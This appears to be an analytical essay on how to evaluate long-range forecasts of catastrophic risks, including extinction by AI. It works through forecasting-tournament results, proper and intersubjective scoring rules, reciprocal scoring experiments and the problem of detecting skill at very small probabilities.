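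The 5% figure applies to single questions, and participants did not say how they would respond to several surprises at once. Ten cruxes that each removed 5% might together remove a large part of the gap if they were unrelated, or hardly more than 5% if they all shared one cause. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions. Those resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, though this comparison rests on the judgments of only eight forecasters.

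The researchers selected the sceptics for their low estimates, so the sceptics' continued doubt is weaker evidence against the case for concern than the same doubt among randomly chosen superforecasters would be. Some readers nevertheless took that doubt as evidence that the case is weak. One commenter noted that several people in the concerned group had records as good as the superforecasters' on questions that resolved within months.

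### What the 2030 questions could settle

As of October 2026, FRI does not appear to have published newer scores for the tournament. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and another in 2050, and the organizers plan to compare people's accuracy across all three dates. The 2030 results will show whether people who forecast well two years ahead also forecast well eight years ahead, and whether people who are accurate at eight years hold different views of the risks for 2100.

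A recent experiment on language models shows that short-range accuracy may not persist at longer range. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested 28 models on forecasts of quantities such as population, territory and treasury in a simulated world. At the shortest horizon, models with higher scores on a general index of ability made better forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.67. At the longest horizon, the correlation was −0.42, so the more capable models tended to do worse. Someone who chose a model by its short-range results would have chosen badly for the long range. However, the 95% interval for the second correlation runs from −0.72 to −0.02, which only just excludes zero, and the habits that work in a simulated world may differ from those that work in the real one.

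Many of the 2024 and 2030 questions concern the same quantities, so accuracy could seem to persist even if skill did not. A participant who expected hydrogen to become cheap quickly was wrong about 2024 and, if the price stays high, will be wrong about 2030 for the same reason. The organizers could reduce this problem by scoring the change each person's forecasts implied between 2024 and 2030, as researchers could do with Tetlock's nuclear forecasts. They could also report results for each subject separately, so that successes on AI do not cancel failures on climate.

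One of the 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of an influential book on superintelligent machines, will have said that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.1 to 1. Other questions cover employment, software's share of the American economy, global temperature, health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons.

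A yes from Bostrom would be strong evidence that the superforecasters had underestimated the speed of AI progress. It would be much weaker evidence about extinction, because the sceptics in the follow-up were nearly certain that powerful AI would arrive this century and still put the risk of catastrophe near 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much anyone should change their estimate for 2100 if one side is mostly right about 2030. If both sides said before 2030 how much they would change theirs, neither could choose a convenient answer after seeing who was right.

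## Whether a record can show skill at very small probabilities

Most of the disputed estimates of extinction by AI lie below 5%, but superforecasters were not selected on questions about such unlikely events. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the question writers for the American intelligence tournament aimed for events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening, since much easier or harder questions would not have separated good forecasters from bad. They were replying to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who had called superforecasting a "masquerade" as a guide to extreme events. Tetlock's team concede that their methods will probably help less as events become rarer, but nobody has tested how quickly the benefit declines.

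Rough figures for superforecasters show why rarity matters. To catch half of the events that will happen, they must accept false alarms on 16% of those that won't. If 30% of the events happen, that means about three false alarms for every four correct ones. If only one in 1,000 happens, it means about 320 false alarms for every correct one, even if the superforecasters tell the two kinds of event apart just as well.

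Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that a record cannot expose a forecaster who exaggerates tail risks.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

AI as Normal Technology describes two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The paper estimates that each must make about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before F has a 95% chance of the better average score.

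A footnote gives the reasoning in orders of magnitude. If e is G's floor of 0.01, F's average advantage per event is of order e² under the log score and e³ under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor take the variance of both scores to be about 0.1 and conclude that the number of events needed grows as 1/e⁴ and 1/e⁶, respectively. With e = 0.01, that is a hundred million events under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score.

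Working the sums out in full gives an advantage of e²/4, or 0.000025, under the log score and e³/3, or 0.00000033, under the Brier score. The number of events needed is then

n = 1.645² × V ÷ advantage²

where V is the variance of the difference between the two forecasters' scores on one event. V depends on whether they forecast the same events, and in the essay they do not. V is then the sum of the two scores' own variances, which are 0.25 each under the log score and 0.039 each under the Brier score. That requires 2.1 billion events under the log score, about 20 times the essay's figure, and 1.9 trillion under the Brier score.

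If F and G forecast the same events, they give identical answers to 99% of the questions, so their scores on those questions are the same. V falls from 0.5 to 0.000025 under the log score, and by a factor of more than 20 million under the Brier score. The formula then gives 108,000 events for the log score and 81,000 for the Brier score. These figures are slightly too low, because the result depends on a few rare events and a bell curve describes so few poorly. Correcting for this raises them to about 140,000 and 100,000.

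| Design | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The essay's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events, recalculated | 2.1 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Same events | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| Same events, counting only those with a true probability below 1% | 1,400 | 1,000 |

Pairing helps so much because nearly all the luck comes from questions with middling probabilities, which are unrelated to G's fault, and that luck cancels when both forecasters answer the same questions.

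The choice of scoring rule matters less than the design. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the log score for such questions because it is more sensitive at low probabilities. It does give forecasters a stronger reason to take care, but it also magnifies the effect of each rare event that happens, so distinguishing F from G takes slightly more questions than with the Brier score.

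Even 100,000 questions is far more than anyone will ask, since the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172. But 99% of those questions contribute nothing, so a researcher could ask only about events to which F gives a probability below 1%. About 1,400 questions would then be enough under the log score, which would make the study large but conceivable. Its weakness is that only about seven of the events would happen, and a single war or epidemic could account for three of them.

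G also usually exaggerates by only a small amount, because the rare events in the example have an average probability of 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million, and that error is easier to catch. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 299 independent events and none happens, the chance of that result was just under 5% according to the forecaster's own probabilities.

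| Probability given to every event | Events needed, with none happening, to reject it at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 3% (median AI expert on extinction by AI) | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster on the same question) | 787 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 3 million |

So researchers can detect gross exaggeration if they score the rare questions separately. It would stay hidden in an overall average, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. A lead of 0.02 Brier points on ordinary questions is 60,000 times as large as the penalty for G's floor.

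Existing records are too short for such a test. Even if all 38 resolved questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had concerned unlikely events that did not occur, someone who gave each event a 1% chance would have put the chance of none occurring at 68%.

A longer test would still not refute the reference-class argument. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of three hundred possible coups and volcanic eruptions, and none happened, that could show that he sets such probabilities too high, but he might still be right about AI.

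### Whether the log score rewards high estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring pushes estimates of small probabilities up. Because the log score gives an infinite penalty when an event assigned zero probability happens, they conclude that someone unsure of a small probability should rationally report the high end of their range.

However, any forecast above zero avoids the infinite penalty, and the log score also penalizes overestimates. If the true probability is 1%, reporting 0.1% worsens the expected score by 0.014 log points, and reporting 10% worsens it by 0.071, about five times as much. The overestimate loses more on average because it incurs a small penalty on almost every question, while the underestimate incurs a large one only when the rare event happens.

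Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of some disaster is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The table shows the expected log score for four probabilities the forecaster could report.

| Report | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (low end) | −0.0342 |
| 0.1% (median) | −0.0266 |
| 0.37% (mean) | −0.0244 |
| 1% (high end) | −0.0271 |

The best report is the mean, and reporting the high end scores slightly worse than reporting the median. The mean is the best report under every proper scoring rule, because the expected score depends only on the forecaster's overall probability of the event, which is the mean. Under the Brier score, which has no infinite penalty, the best report is still 0.37%.

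In another footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the mean is the best number to report but suggest that the median may be closer to the intuitive sense of a "true belief". The mean is higher here because the range extends much further above the median than below it. It still gives the right frequency if the forecaster's uncertainty is justified, since 37 out of 10,000 such disasters will then happen, while the median implies only ten.

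A reader can still misunderstand the mean. Ninety per cent of the 0.37% comes from the possibility that the risk is 1%. Similarly, someone who gives a one-in-ten chance to a theory that implies a 10% risk, and otherwise sees no danger, should report 1% even though they believe the risk is most likely zero. Publishing the range next to the mean would show this.

Some scholars want scoring to penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because they consider underestimating a far worse mistake. Karger and colleagues disagree, and would collect unbiased forecasts and let policymakers decide how cautious to be. They argue that if policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should educate them rather than adjust the forecasts.

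### How people answer when the numbers get small

Testing someone's record is of little use if their stated probabilities don't match what they believe. In *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, about a survey that raises this doubt. The institute asked several hundred members of the public about the risks by 2100. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both were between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures.

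The researchers then surveyed the same people again and gave them a list of known probabilities for comparison, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, respectively 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than before. The second survey also asked for odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages, so either the list or the new format could have caused the drop.

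When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only "very unlikely" and picked whatever number seemed to express it. If so, we can't infer much about what they believed from an answer of either 5% or 1 in 15 million.

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried this on superforecasters or experts. Their answers may change less, because they are more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks. But the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If the experts' estimate of 3% fell by a factor of 6,000, a hundredth of the factor for the public, it would become 1 in 200,000.

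One remedy is to look for better ways of asking by testing them on questions with known answers. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. When Karger told her the chance of dying from lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He put the true chance for stings at around 1 in 50,000. Researchers can measure the error in such answers immediately, so they do not need thousands of outcomes to average out luck.

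Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment that compared ways of asking people for very small probabilities. Among the first few hundred participants, some ways produced more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that the result might not hold up. Even if it does, the experiment tested answers about risks like deaths by lightning and stings, which have base rates that someone can look up. Better questions could stop people from saying 5% when they mean one in a million, but people still wouldn't know which figure is right for extinction.

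There is some evidence that forecasters can make fine distinctions among fairly small probabilities. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, reported that precise numbers improved accuracy most when the probabilities were very small. But his example was the difference between 5% and 2%, which are both much larger than one in a thousand or one in a million.

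Simulated worlds could test skill at very small probabilities. A computer can run an invented world a million times and count how often a disaster happens, so the researcher knows the true probability even if it is 1 in 10,000. Karger and colleagues proposed such exercises as practice for judging probabilities below 1%. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists them among the institute's plans, along with checks on whether forecasters contradict themselves when comparing tiny risks. But skill in an invented world may not carry over to the real one. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a century of research has shown that training is hard to transfer even between subjects that differ only superficially.

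### Precursors and conditional steps

Researchers can also avoid asking about tiny probabilities directly. Tetlock and colleagues suggest forecasting more frequent events that might give early warning of a catastrophe, such as small naval clashes in the South China Sea before a war between China and the United States. Suppose a forecaster gives a clash a 20% chance and thinks that one clash in 1,000 would lead to such a war. The implied risk of war by this route is 1 in 5,000. Outcomes of similar questions can test the forecaster's 20% forecasts, but not the 1 in 1,000 estimate that makes the war a tail risk.

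Choosing the precursors requires judgement. Karger and colleagues want indicators that correlate strongly with the catastrophe and only weakly with one another, but nobody can measure a correlation with something that has never happened. Early results are discouraging. Morris acknowledges that many of the tournament's short-range questions did not separate the experts from the superforecasters.

Breaking a risk into conditional steps lets forecasters work with probabilities they have some experience estimating. A risk of 1 in 10,000 might consist of four steps, each with a 10% chance if the previous one has happened. Karger and colleagues recommend drawing the steps as a tree, which also shows how the forecaster thinks one event would lead to another. But small errors multiply, so someone who says 15% instead of 10% at each step gets a total about five times too high.

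Researchers also can't score forecasts for most of the steps, because each step can be scored only if the one before it has happened. In this example, the second step could be scored once in ten attempts and the fourth once in 1,000. For AI, the early steps might concern what machines can do, and the last ones whether people could regain control of an escaped system. Forecasters could build a record on the early steps within a few years, but hardly any on the last ones.

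The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional trees to produce its 75 questions about AI. Forecasters judged those questions unusually informative, but this does not show that multiplying the probabilities of the steps estimates the final risk more accurately than asking for it directly. Researchers could test this in a simulated world, or on rare events with a known frequency, by giving half the forecasters the steps and the other half only the final question.

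## Scoring forecasters against one another when there is no outcome

Intersubjective scores compare forecasts only with one another, so they are available as soon as everyone has answered, even when the question is about human extinction. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to a newspaper beauty contest that John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. Supporters of these scores hope that forecasters will reach the truth by trying to predict one another. But forecasters can also score well by agreeing on a wrong answer, just as Keynes's readers can win by all picking a face that none of them finds beautiful.

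Paying people simply to agree also elicits only common knowledge, as Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) point out in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Suppose the public evidence puts the risk of an engineered epidemic at 10%, but a biologist has an unpublished result that raises her own estimate to 30%. The colleague whose answer will determine her pay has not seen the result and will say about 10%. She therefore earns most by saying 10% too, and the organizers never learn what she knows.

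### Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a way around this in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

Score = ln(xₖ ÷ ȳₖ) + α × Σ xⱼ ln(yⱼ ÷ xⱼ)

Here k is the answer the respondent chose, xₖ is the share of people who chose it, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it. The sum covers all possible answers j, and yⱼ is the share the respondent predicted for answer j. The sum is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The organizers choose the weight α, which is 1 in the example below.

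Suppose 100 experts say whether they think the chance of a nuclear war before 2100 is above 10%. Thirty say yes, and each of them predicts that 40% of the group will say yes. The other seventy say no, and each of them predicts that 15% will say yes.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave this answer | 30% | 70% |
| Predicted share (geometric mean) | 20% | 77% |
| Score for the answer | 0.40 | −0.09 |
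| Score for the prediction | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Total | 0.38 | −0.16 |

"Yes" is the minority answer, but it is surprisingly common, so the people who gave it score best.

The reward encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will usually expect that belief to be more common than a person who doesn't hold it would, and will therefore expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common it is. If those who said yes trust their own prediction of 40% and know what the other camp predicts, they expect a score of 0.59 for answering yes and −0.21 for answering no. By the same calculation, those who said no expect 0.05 for no and −0.15 for yes, so both camps expect to score higher by telling the truth. Prelec proved that if the group is large and its members would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence,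 honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie.

People can answer honestly and still be wrong. Prelec and two colleagues later used the same two questions to look for correct answers, choosing whichever answer "most outperforms expectations", as MIT puts it. The usual example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who wrongly think so expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect most people to get it wrong. "No" is therefore more common than predicted, so the method chooses it even if most people say yes. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* explains that the method helps where a majority without special knowledge would outvote the experts.

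The method works only if some members of the crowd know the answer, and perhaps nobody does for extinction by 2100. An answer can also be more common than people predicted for reasons unrelated to its truth. If the 30 experts who said yes belonged to a movement that the other 70 had barely heard of, the 70 would underestimate how many experts would say yes, and the method would pick "yes" whether or not the movement was right.

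### Reciprocal scoring

Tetlock, Mellers and two co-authors developed reciprocal scoring as a simpler method for small groups of proven forecasters. The organizers divide the forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

The paper on the method illustrates the danger with a question that nobody alive will see resolved, how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie each submit a number without knowing the others' answers. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize only if all three give the same number. All three saying 0 is an equilibrium, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize, and the same is true of 100 million and 500 million.

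To exclude the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues add four assumptions:

- Anna always does the serious work.
- Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the game does, though they need not know who.
- The prize is worth the effort.
- Everyone who does the work expects the others who do it to reach the same answer.

If Anna does the modelling, Bob and Charlie can win only by matching her, so they have to do it too. The argument holds for any number of players, because one diligent forecaster can disrupt the others' agreement on a low-effort forecast.

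But this argument depends on the all-or-nothing prize. In practice, the authors instead pay forecasters for how close they come to the other team's median. If eleven members of a team of twelve say 100 million and Anna says 500 million, the median is 100 million, so everyone on the other team does best by saying 100 million. Although one honest worker is enough in the game, forecasters in the tournament must believe that most of the other team will work hard.

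A second model in the paper, in which forecasters care a little about being right as well as about the prize, is closer to the tournament. Suppose a forecaster gives a tenth of the weight to the truth and the rest to matching the others. Her research suggests 500 million, and she expects the others to say 100 million, so her best answer is 140 million. If the others reason in the same way, she should expect 140 million from them and raise her own answer to 176 million. This continues until everyone reports 500 million. A bigger prize then encourages more effort, since better research brings a forecaster closer to both the truth and the others.

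This result assumes that each forecaster's research is correct on average and that their errors are independent. If all their sources exaggerate by the same amount, everyone's report will be too high, but their reciprocal scores will be just as good. A bigger prize will bring their reports closer together without correcting the shared error.

The authors list ways the method could fail and propose remedies. Forecasters might shade their answers towards a bias they expect in others, so the organizers should recruit people known for good calibration. Friends on opposite teams might collude, so the teams should be anonymous. To discourage laziness, the organizers can require everyone to contribute to their team's discussion. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that the method depends heavily on reputation, because if the tournament includes many weak forecasters, the strong ones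 will correctly predict weak answers and submit those.

### An experiment with outcomes

The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would resolve within a month. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers. The ten questions were about quantities on 30 June, such as new COVID-19 cases in India, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. For each question, participants gave the five values that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below.

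The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes, awarded for the best Brier scores. Another competed for the same prizes, awarded for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win the prizes only by lottery. The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average error. Lower is better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raised its average.

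| Group | People | Error of the middle number | Error of all five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The researchers had named the middle number in advance as their main measure. On that measure, the reciprocal and Brier groups did about equally well (p = 0.40), and the reciprocal group beat the control group (p = 0.001). On all five numbers, the reciprocal group again beat the control group but did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03).

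The five-number measure is hard to interpret because it is not proper. It adds up the squared distance between each of the five numbers and the outcome, which rewards false certainty. If a temperature turns out to be 75 degrees, someone who honestly gave a range of 60 to 90 loses points for both ends of the range, while someone who entered 75 five times gets a perfect score. In the published medians, the reciprocal group's range from lowest to highest number was wider than the Brier group's on eight of the ten questions and equal on the other two. At least part of the reciprocal group's worse result may therefore come from admitting more uncertainty.

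The finding of equal accuracy on the main measure is also imprecise. The groups' means, not medians, differ by 0.06 in favour of Brier scoring, with a 95% interval of about −0.07 to 0.19. That interval includes 0.18, the Brier group's mean lead over the control group, so the comparison can't rule out that the other group gained nothing. All the participants answered the same ten questions, half of them about COVID-19, and other questions might have given a different result.

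A more serious limit is that the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes for the best Brier scores. Participants were therefore predicting the forecasts of people who had a reason to predict real outcomes accurately, which tied the reciprocal score indirectly to those outcomes. On a question about 2100, the panel has no such incentive. The experiment shows that people will work to match a panel that is trying to be accurate, but it does not show that two panels trying only to match each other will produce accurate forecasts.

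### An experiment without outcomes

In a second study, the researchers did have two teams try to predict each other's estimates. Each team had about a dozen forecasters with excellent records, who spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. Nobody could ever observe most of these outcomes, because that would require otherwise identical countries that each adopted a different option.

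The teams had not communicated, but their median estimates of how many lives each policy would save in 2020 had a rank correlation of 0.83. Karger and colleagues see this as a sign that the estimates are stable. But the teams had read the same epidemiological models and news reports, which could also explain the agreement. Astral Codex Ten's author, who had looked into the same policies and decided that one paper was clearly the best, warned that forecasters could reach the same results just by finding that paper and repeating it.

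The forecasters also estimated total deaths with no sudden change of policy, which was the closest the study came to a test against actual outcomes. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of that September. Proven forecasters who are paid to predict one another can therefore still make large errors after two weeks of work. Their estimates of the policies' effects may still have been right, since someone can misjudge an epidemic and know which measures slow it.

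In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They estimated the average difference at 15%. A theory in which honesty is always the best strategy predicts no difference, but this difference was small compared with the errors in the forecasts of deaths.

### Proxies and markets that settle themselves

Other researchers put an estimate of the truth in place of the missing outcome. In the proxy scoring rules of Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, this might be the average forecast of a crowd. In the simplest version, a forecaster who reports q receives a penalty of (q − m)², where m is the proxy. If m equals the true probability p on average, the expected penalty is

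(q − p)² + variance of m

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, as with the Brier score. A proxy can also reduce the effect of luck. If an event has a true probability of 30%, its outcome is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, while a good crowd's forecast might typically miss the true probability by only ten. In data from a large geopolitical tournament, Witkowski and colleagues found that their proxy scores were competitive with proper scores when there were few questions.

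The advantage disappears if the proxy is biased. If the crowd forecast used as the proxy is 20 points too low on average, the best-scoring forecast is also 20 points too low, and asking more questions makes the score more reliably rank forecasters who share that bias above more accurate ones.

Surrogate scoring rules correct a forecaster's score for the known error rate of the judgments used in place of outcomes. Suppose a panel decides whether an event happened and is wrong 20% of the time in either direction. A forecaster who gave 90% would have a Brier score of 0.01 if the event happened. Under the corrected rule, he scores −0.26 when the panel says yes and 1.08 when it says no. If the event did happen, the panel says yes 80% of the time, so his average score is still 0.01. To estimate the error rate without knowing any outcomes, researchers compare several people's answers over many similar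 questions. They have to assume that people's mistakes are independent, because this comparison can't distinguish a mistake everyone shares from a correct answer.

Srinivasan and colleagues build the proxy into a prediction market. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market may close at random, and the last forecast then serves as the outcome. Each person's payment depends on how much he or she improved on the previous forecast:

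Payment = r ln(q ÷ m) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − m))

where m is the previous forecast, q the new one and r the last. Someone who moves the market from 20% to 30% earns 0.08 if it closes at 40%, and loses 0.03 if it closes at 20%. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody has improved on anything and nobody earns anything, which makes lazy agreement unattractive.

Forecasters might still exaggerate to mislead those who come after them. To prevent this, the last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else is judged by someone who has seen enough further independent information to outweigh any single lie. The proof requires each forecaster's evidence to have at least some minimum value and to be independent of everyone else's, given the truth. Forecasters who have all read the same few arguments about AI may not meet this condition, because the later ones would have little new evidence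 to add.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical and calls a market without an outside outcome a bubble with no fundamental value. It also rejects the apparent success of a prediction market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which was right 75% of the time. The organizers paid traders at the final prices because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected payment on the real results when they made their forecasts, so the case is little evidence of how traders behave when they know that no result will come.

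A chain of ordinary markets could still tie forecasts to the outcome. Astral Codex Ten discusses a reader's proposal in which traders in 2095 would bet on an event in 2100, traders in 2090 would bet on the 2095 price, and so on back to the present. Nobody would have to lock up money for more than five years. But if the event were extinction, the last market could never pay the traders who correctly predicted it.

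### Whether closeness to the crowd predicts accuracy

Researchers can check whether the forecasters closest to the crowd later prove more accurate, whatever their incentives. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) did this in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*. Everyone in their experiment forecast the same events at the same times, so nobody gained by answering later or choosing easier questions. Scores based on similarity to other forecasters were available immediately and validly and reliably estimated forecasting talent. Small groups chosen by these scores, and sometimes single forecasters, were nearly as accurate as much larger crowds. Scores based on predicting what others believed were also useful.

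Intersubjective scores, which rate forecasters by how close they are to the crowd, probably work because crowd averages tend to be accurate, as they were in Tetlock's nuclear forecasts and the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Careless forecasters are far from both the crowd and the truth, so the score can identify them before the outcome is known. It works less well for a forecaster who is more accurate than the crowd. Suppose an event has a true probability of 60% and the crowd says 30%. If the proxy penalty is the squared distance from the crowd's forecast, a forecaster who says 55% gets a penalty of 0.06 and one who says 20% gets only 0.01, although the first is much closer to the truth.

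The score therefore works best on questions where the average forecast is already good. For long-range questions, researchers are still trying to find out whether it is. On the Mathematical Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament, for example, both groups' medians were years too late, so anyone who matched either median was also wrong.

### Intersubjective scores and the risk of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the participants in the 2022 tournament who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Some readers treat this as a reason to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates.

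It would be a good reason if skill at predicting other participants also meant skill at predicting events this century, but the pattern could arise without any such skill. Most estimates were low, and a few were very high. Suppose the median is 3%, and everyone guesses a figure halfway between the median and their own estimate. Someone who believes the risk is 20% will guess 11.5%, almost four times the median. Someone who believes it is 0.1% will guess 1.55%, about half the median. The more worried person gets the worse score, although both have made the same kind of mistake and neither has shown any knowledge of the risk.

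Karger and colleagues' 2025 paper on the tournament reports evidence of such a mistake. The participants most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. This counts against them as judges of opinion, but expecting too much agreement need not be a disadvantage under Bayesian truth serum. The 30 experts in the earlier example overestimated their own share of the group by ten percentage points and still scored best, because everyone else had underestimated it by more. Two reasonable intersubjective scores can therefore favour opposite sides of the same dispute.

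The Forecasting Research Institute found near-zero correlations between short-range accuracy and risk estimates, so its results do not settle which side is right. Organizers could test the simpler explanation, that people project their own fears onto others, by measuring how well people predict others' views on subjects unrelated to disaster, such as economic growth or the price of solar panels. If people who do well on those questions also give lower estimates of extinction, projection cannot be the reason.

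### Published medians and private knowledge

Forecasters in the first tournament had to guess what the others thought, but the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% for extinction by AI is now public. Anyone paid to predict a similar panel in a later tournament can copy it, which makes it a lazy answer in the pandemic game's sense. This adds a financial motive to the anchoring that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. Organizers can reduce the problem by asking about new dates or conditions for which no median exists. They could also show the published figure to a random half of the forecasters and measure how much it shifts their forecasts.

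Private knowledge creates the opposite problem, because forecasters have a reason to leave it out of their forecasts. The remedy in the reciprocal scoring paper is to use large teams. If a forecaster has found an obscure foreign article, and each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But if only one person on the other team finds it, that person must persuade about half of the team to move the median, and four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament persuaded hardly anyone.

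In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggest "shadowing", in which forecasters answer every long-range question twice, once with what they think will happen and once with what they expect the other team to say. A forecaster with private knowledge can then give 10% as her own view and 3% as her prediction of the others. Organizers could ask for the reasons behind such gaps, which would be more useful than a single number pulled towards the median. Her prediction of the others earns money now, but only an outcome can show whether the 10% was justified.

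### Effort and accuracy

Reciprocal scoring can be used to make forecasters work harder or to identify which of them to believe, and the evidence for these two uses differs. The 2021 experiment supports the first use. Participants under reciprocal scoring spent a median of 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 in the control group and 41 under Brier scoring, and they forecast better than the control group. A grant-maker who needs estimates for 2100 therefore has good reason to prefer reciprocal scoring to no incentive.

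Even this benefit depends on whether forecasters can find relevant evidence. In June 2021, a participant could look up last week's cases or the current oil price in a few minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that equally hard work on extinction would turn up little evidence. The second use, choosing whom to believe, requires more of the scores, and the support for it comes from forecasts whose outcomes arrived soon. The 2022 report recommends treating intersubjective scores "warily" and giving them credibility only when they reduce noise or bias, or predict objective indicators of the truth. It also admits that researchers know too little about when intersubjective and objective scores diverge.

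### A test at long horizons

Researchers could begin with forecasts whose outcomes are already known. For each of the 34 people who answered Tetlock's questions in 1997, they could measure how close the person's forecasts were to the median of the other 33, which requires no knowledge of outcomes. They could then compare these scores with accuracy after 5, 10 and 25 years. If the correlation remained roughly steady over longer horizons, that would be the first direct evidence that intersubjective scores work for long-range forecasts. Any result would be tentative because the data include few nuclear and border changes, and because closeness to the median is only a substitute for asking people to predict one another's forecasts. The 2022 tournament did ask people to make those predictions, so its organizers can repeat the comparison properly when the next questions resolve in 2030.

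A new experiment would have to separate effort from accuracy. Researchers could randomly assign strong forecasters to outcome scoring, reciprocal scoring or no scoring, and give all three groups the same questions with horizons of one, five and fifteen years. The reciprocal teams would have to predict each other's forecasts, not those of a panel that expects to be paid for accuracy. Comparing the groups' accuracy at each horizon would show whether the incentive helps. Comparing individuals within the reciprocal groups would show whether those with the best reciprocal scores were also the most accurate, and whether those scores added information beyond their ordinary track records.

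Researchers could study shared bias more quickly with simulated worlds. They would ask teams to forecast the distant future of invented worlds, and in half of those worlds they would give every forecaster the same misleading report. Since a computer can run each world to its end, the researchers could immediately check whether high reciprocal scores still went with accuracy. By varying how misleading the report was, they could measure how large a shared error has to be before the best-scoring forecasters become the wrong ones to trust. No simulation can measure the shared error in real forecasts about AI or nuclear war, so researchers would still have to judge how large it might be.

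## Checking unresolved forecasts for consistency

Researchers can check a forecast about 2100 for coherence long before they can score it. A person's forecasts are coherent if their probabilities fit together under the rules of probability. Suppose someone gives human extinction by 2100 a 5% chance and a fall in population of at least half by then a 3% chance. Extinction would be such a fall, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong. Researchers can also check whether a forecaster's revisions over the years look like responses to evidence.

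### Risk that builds up over time

If an event has the same probability f in every period, and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

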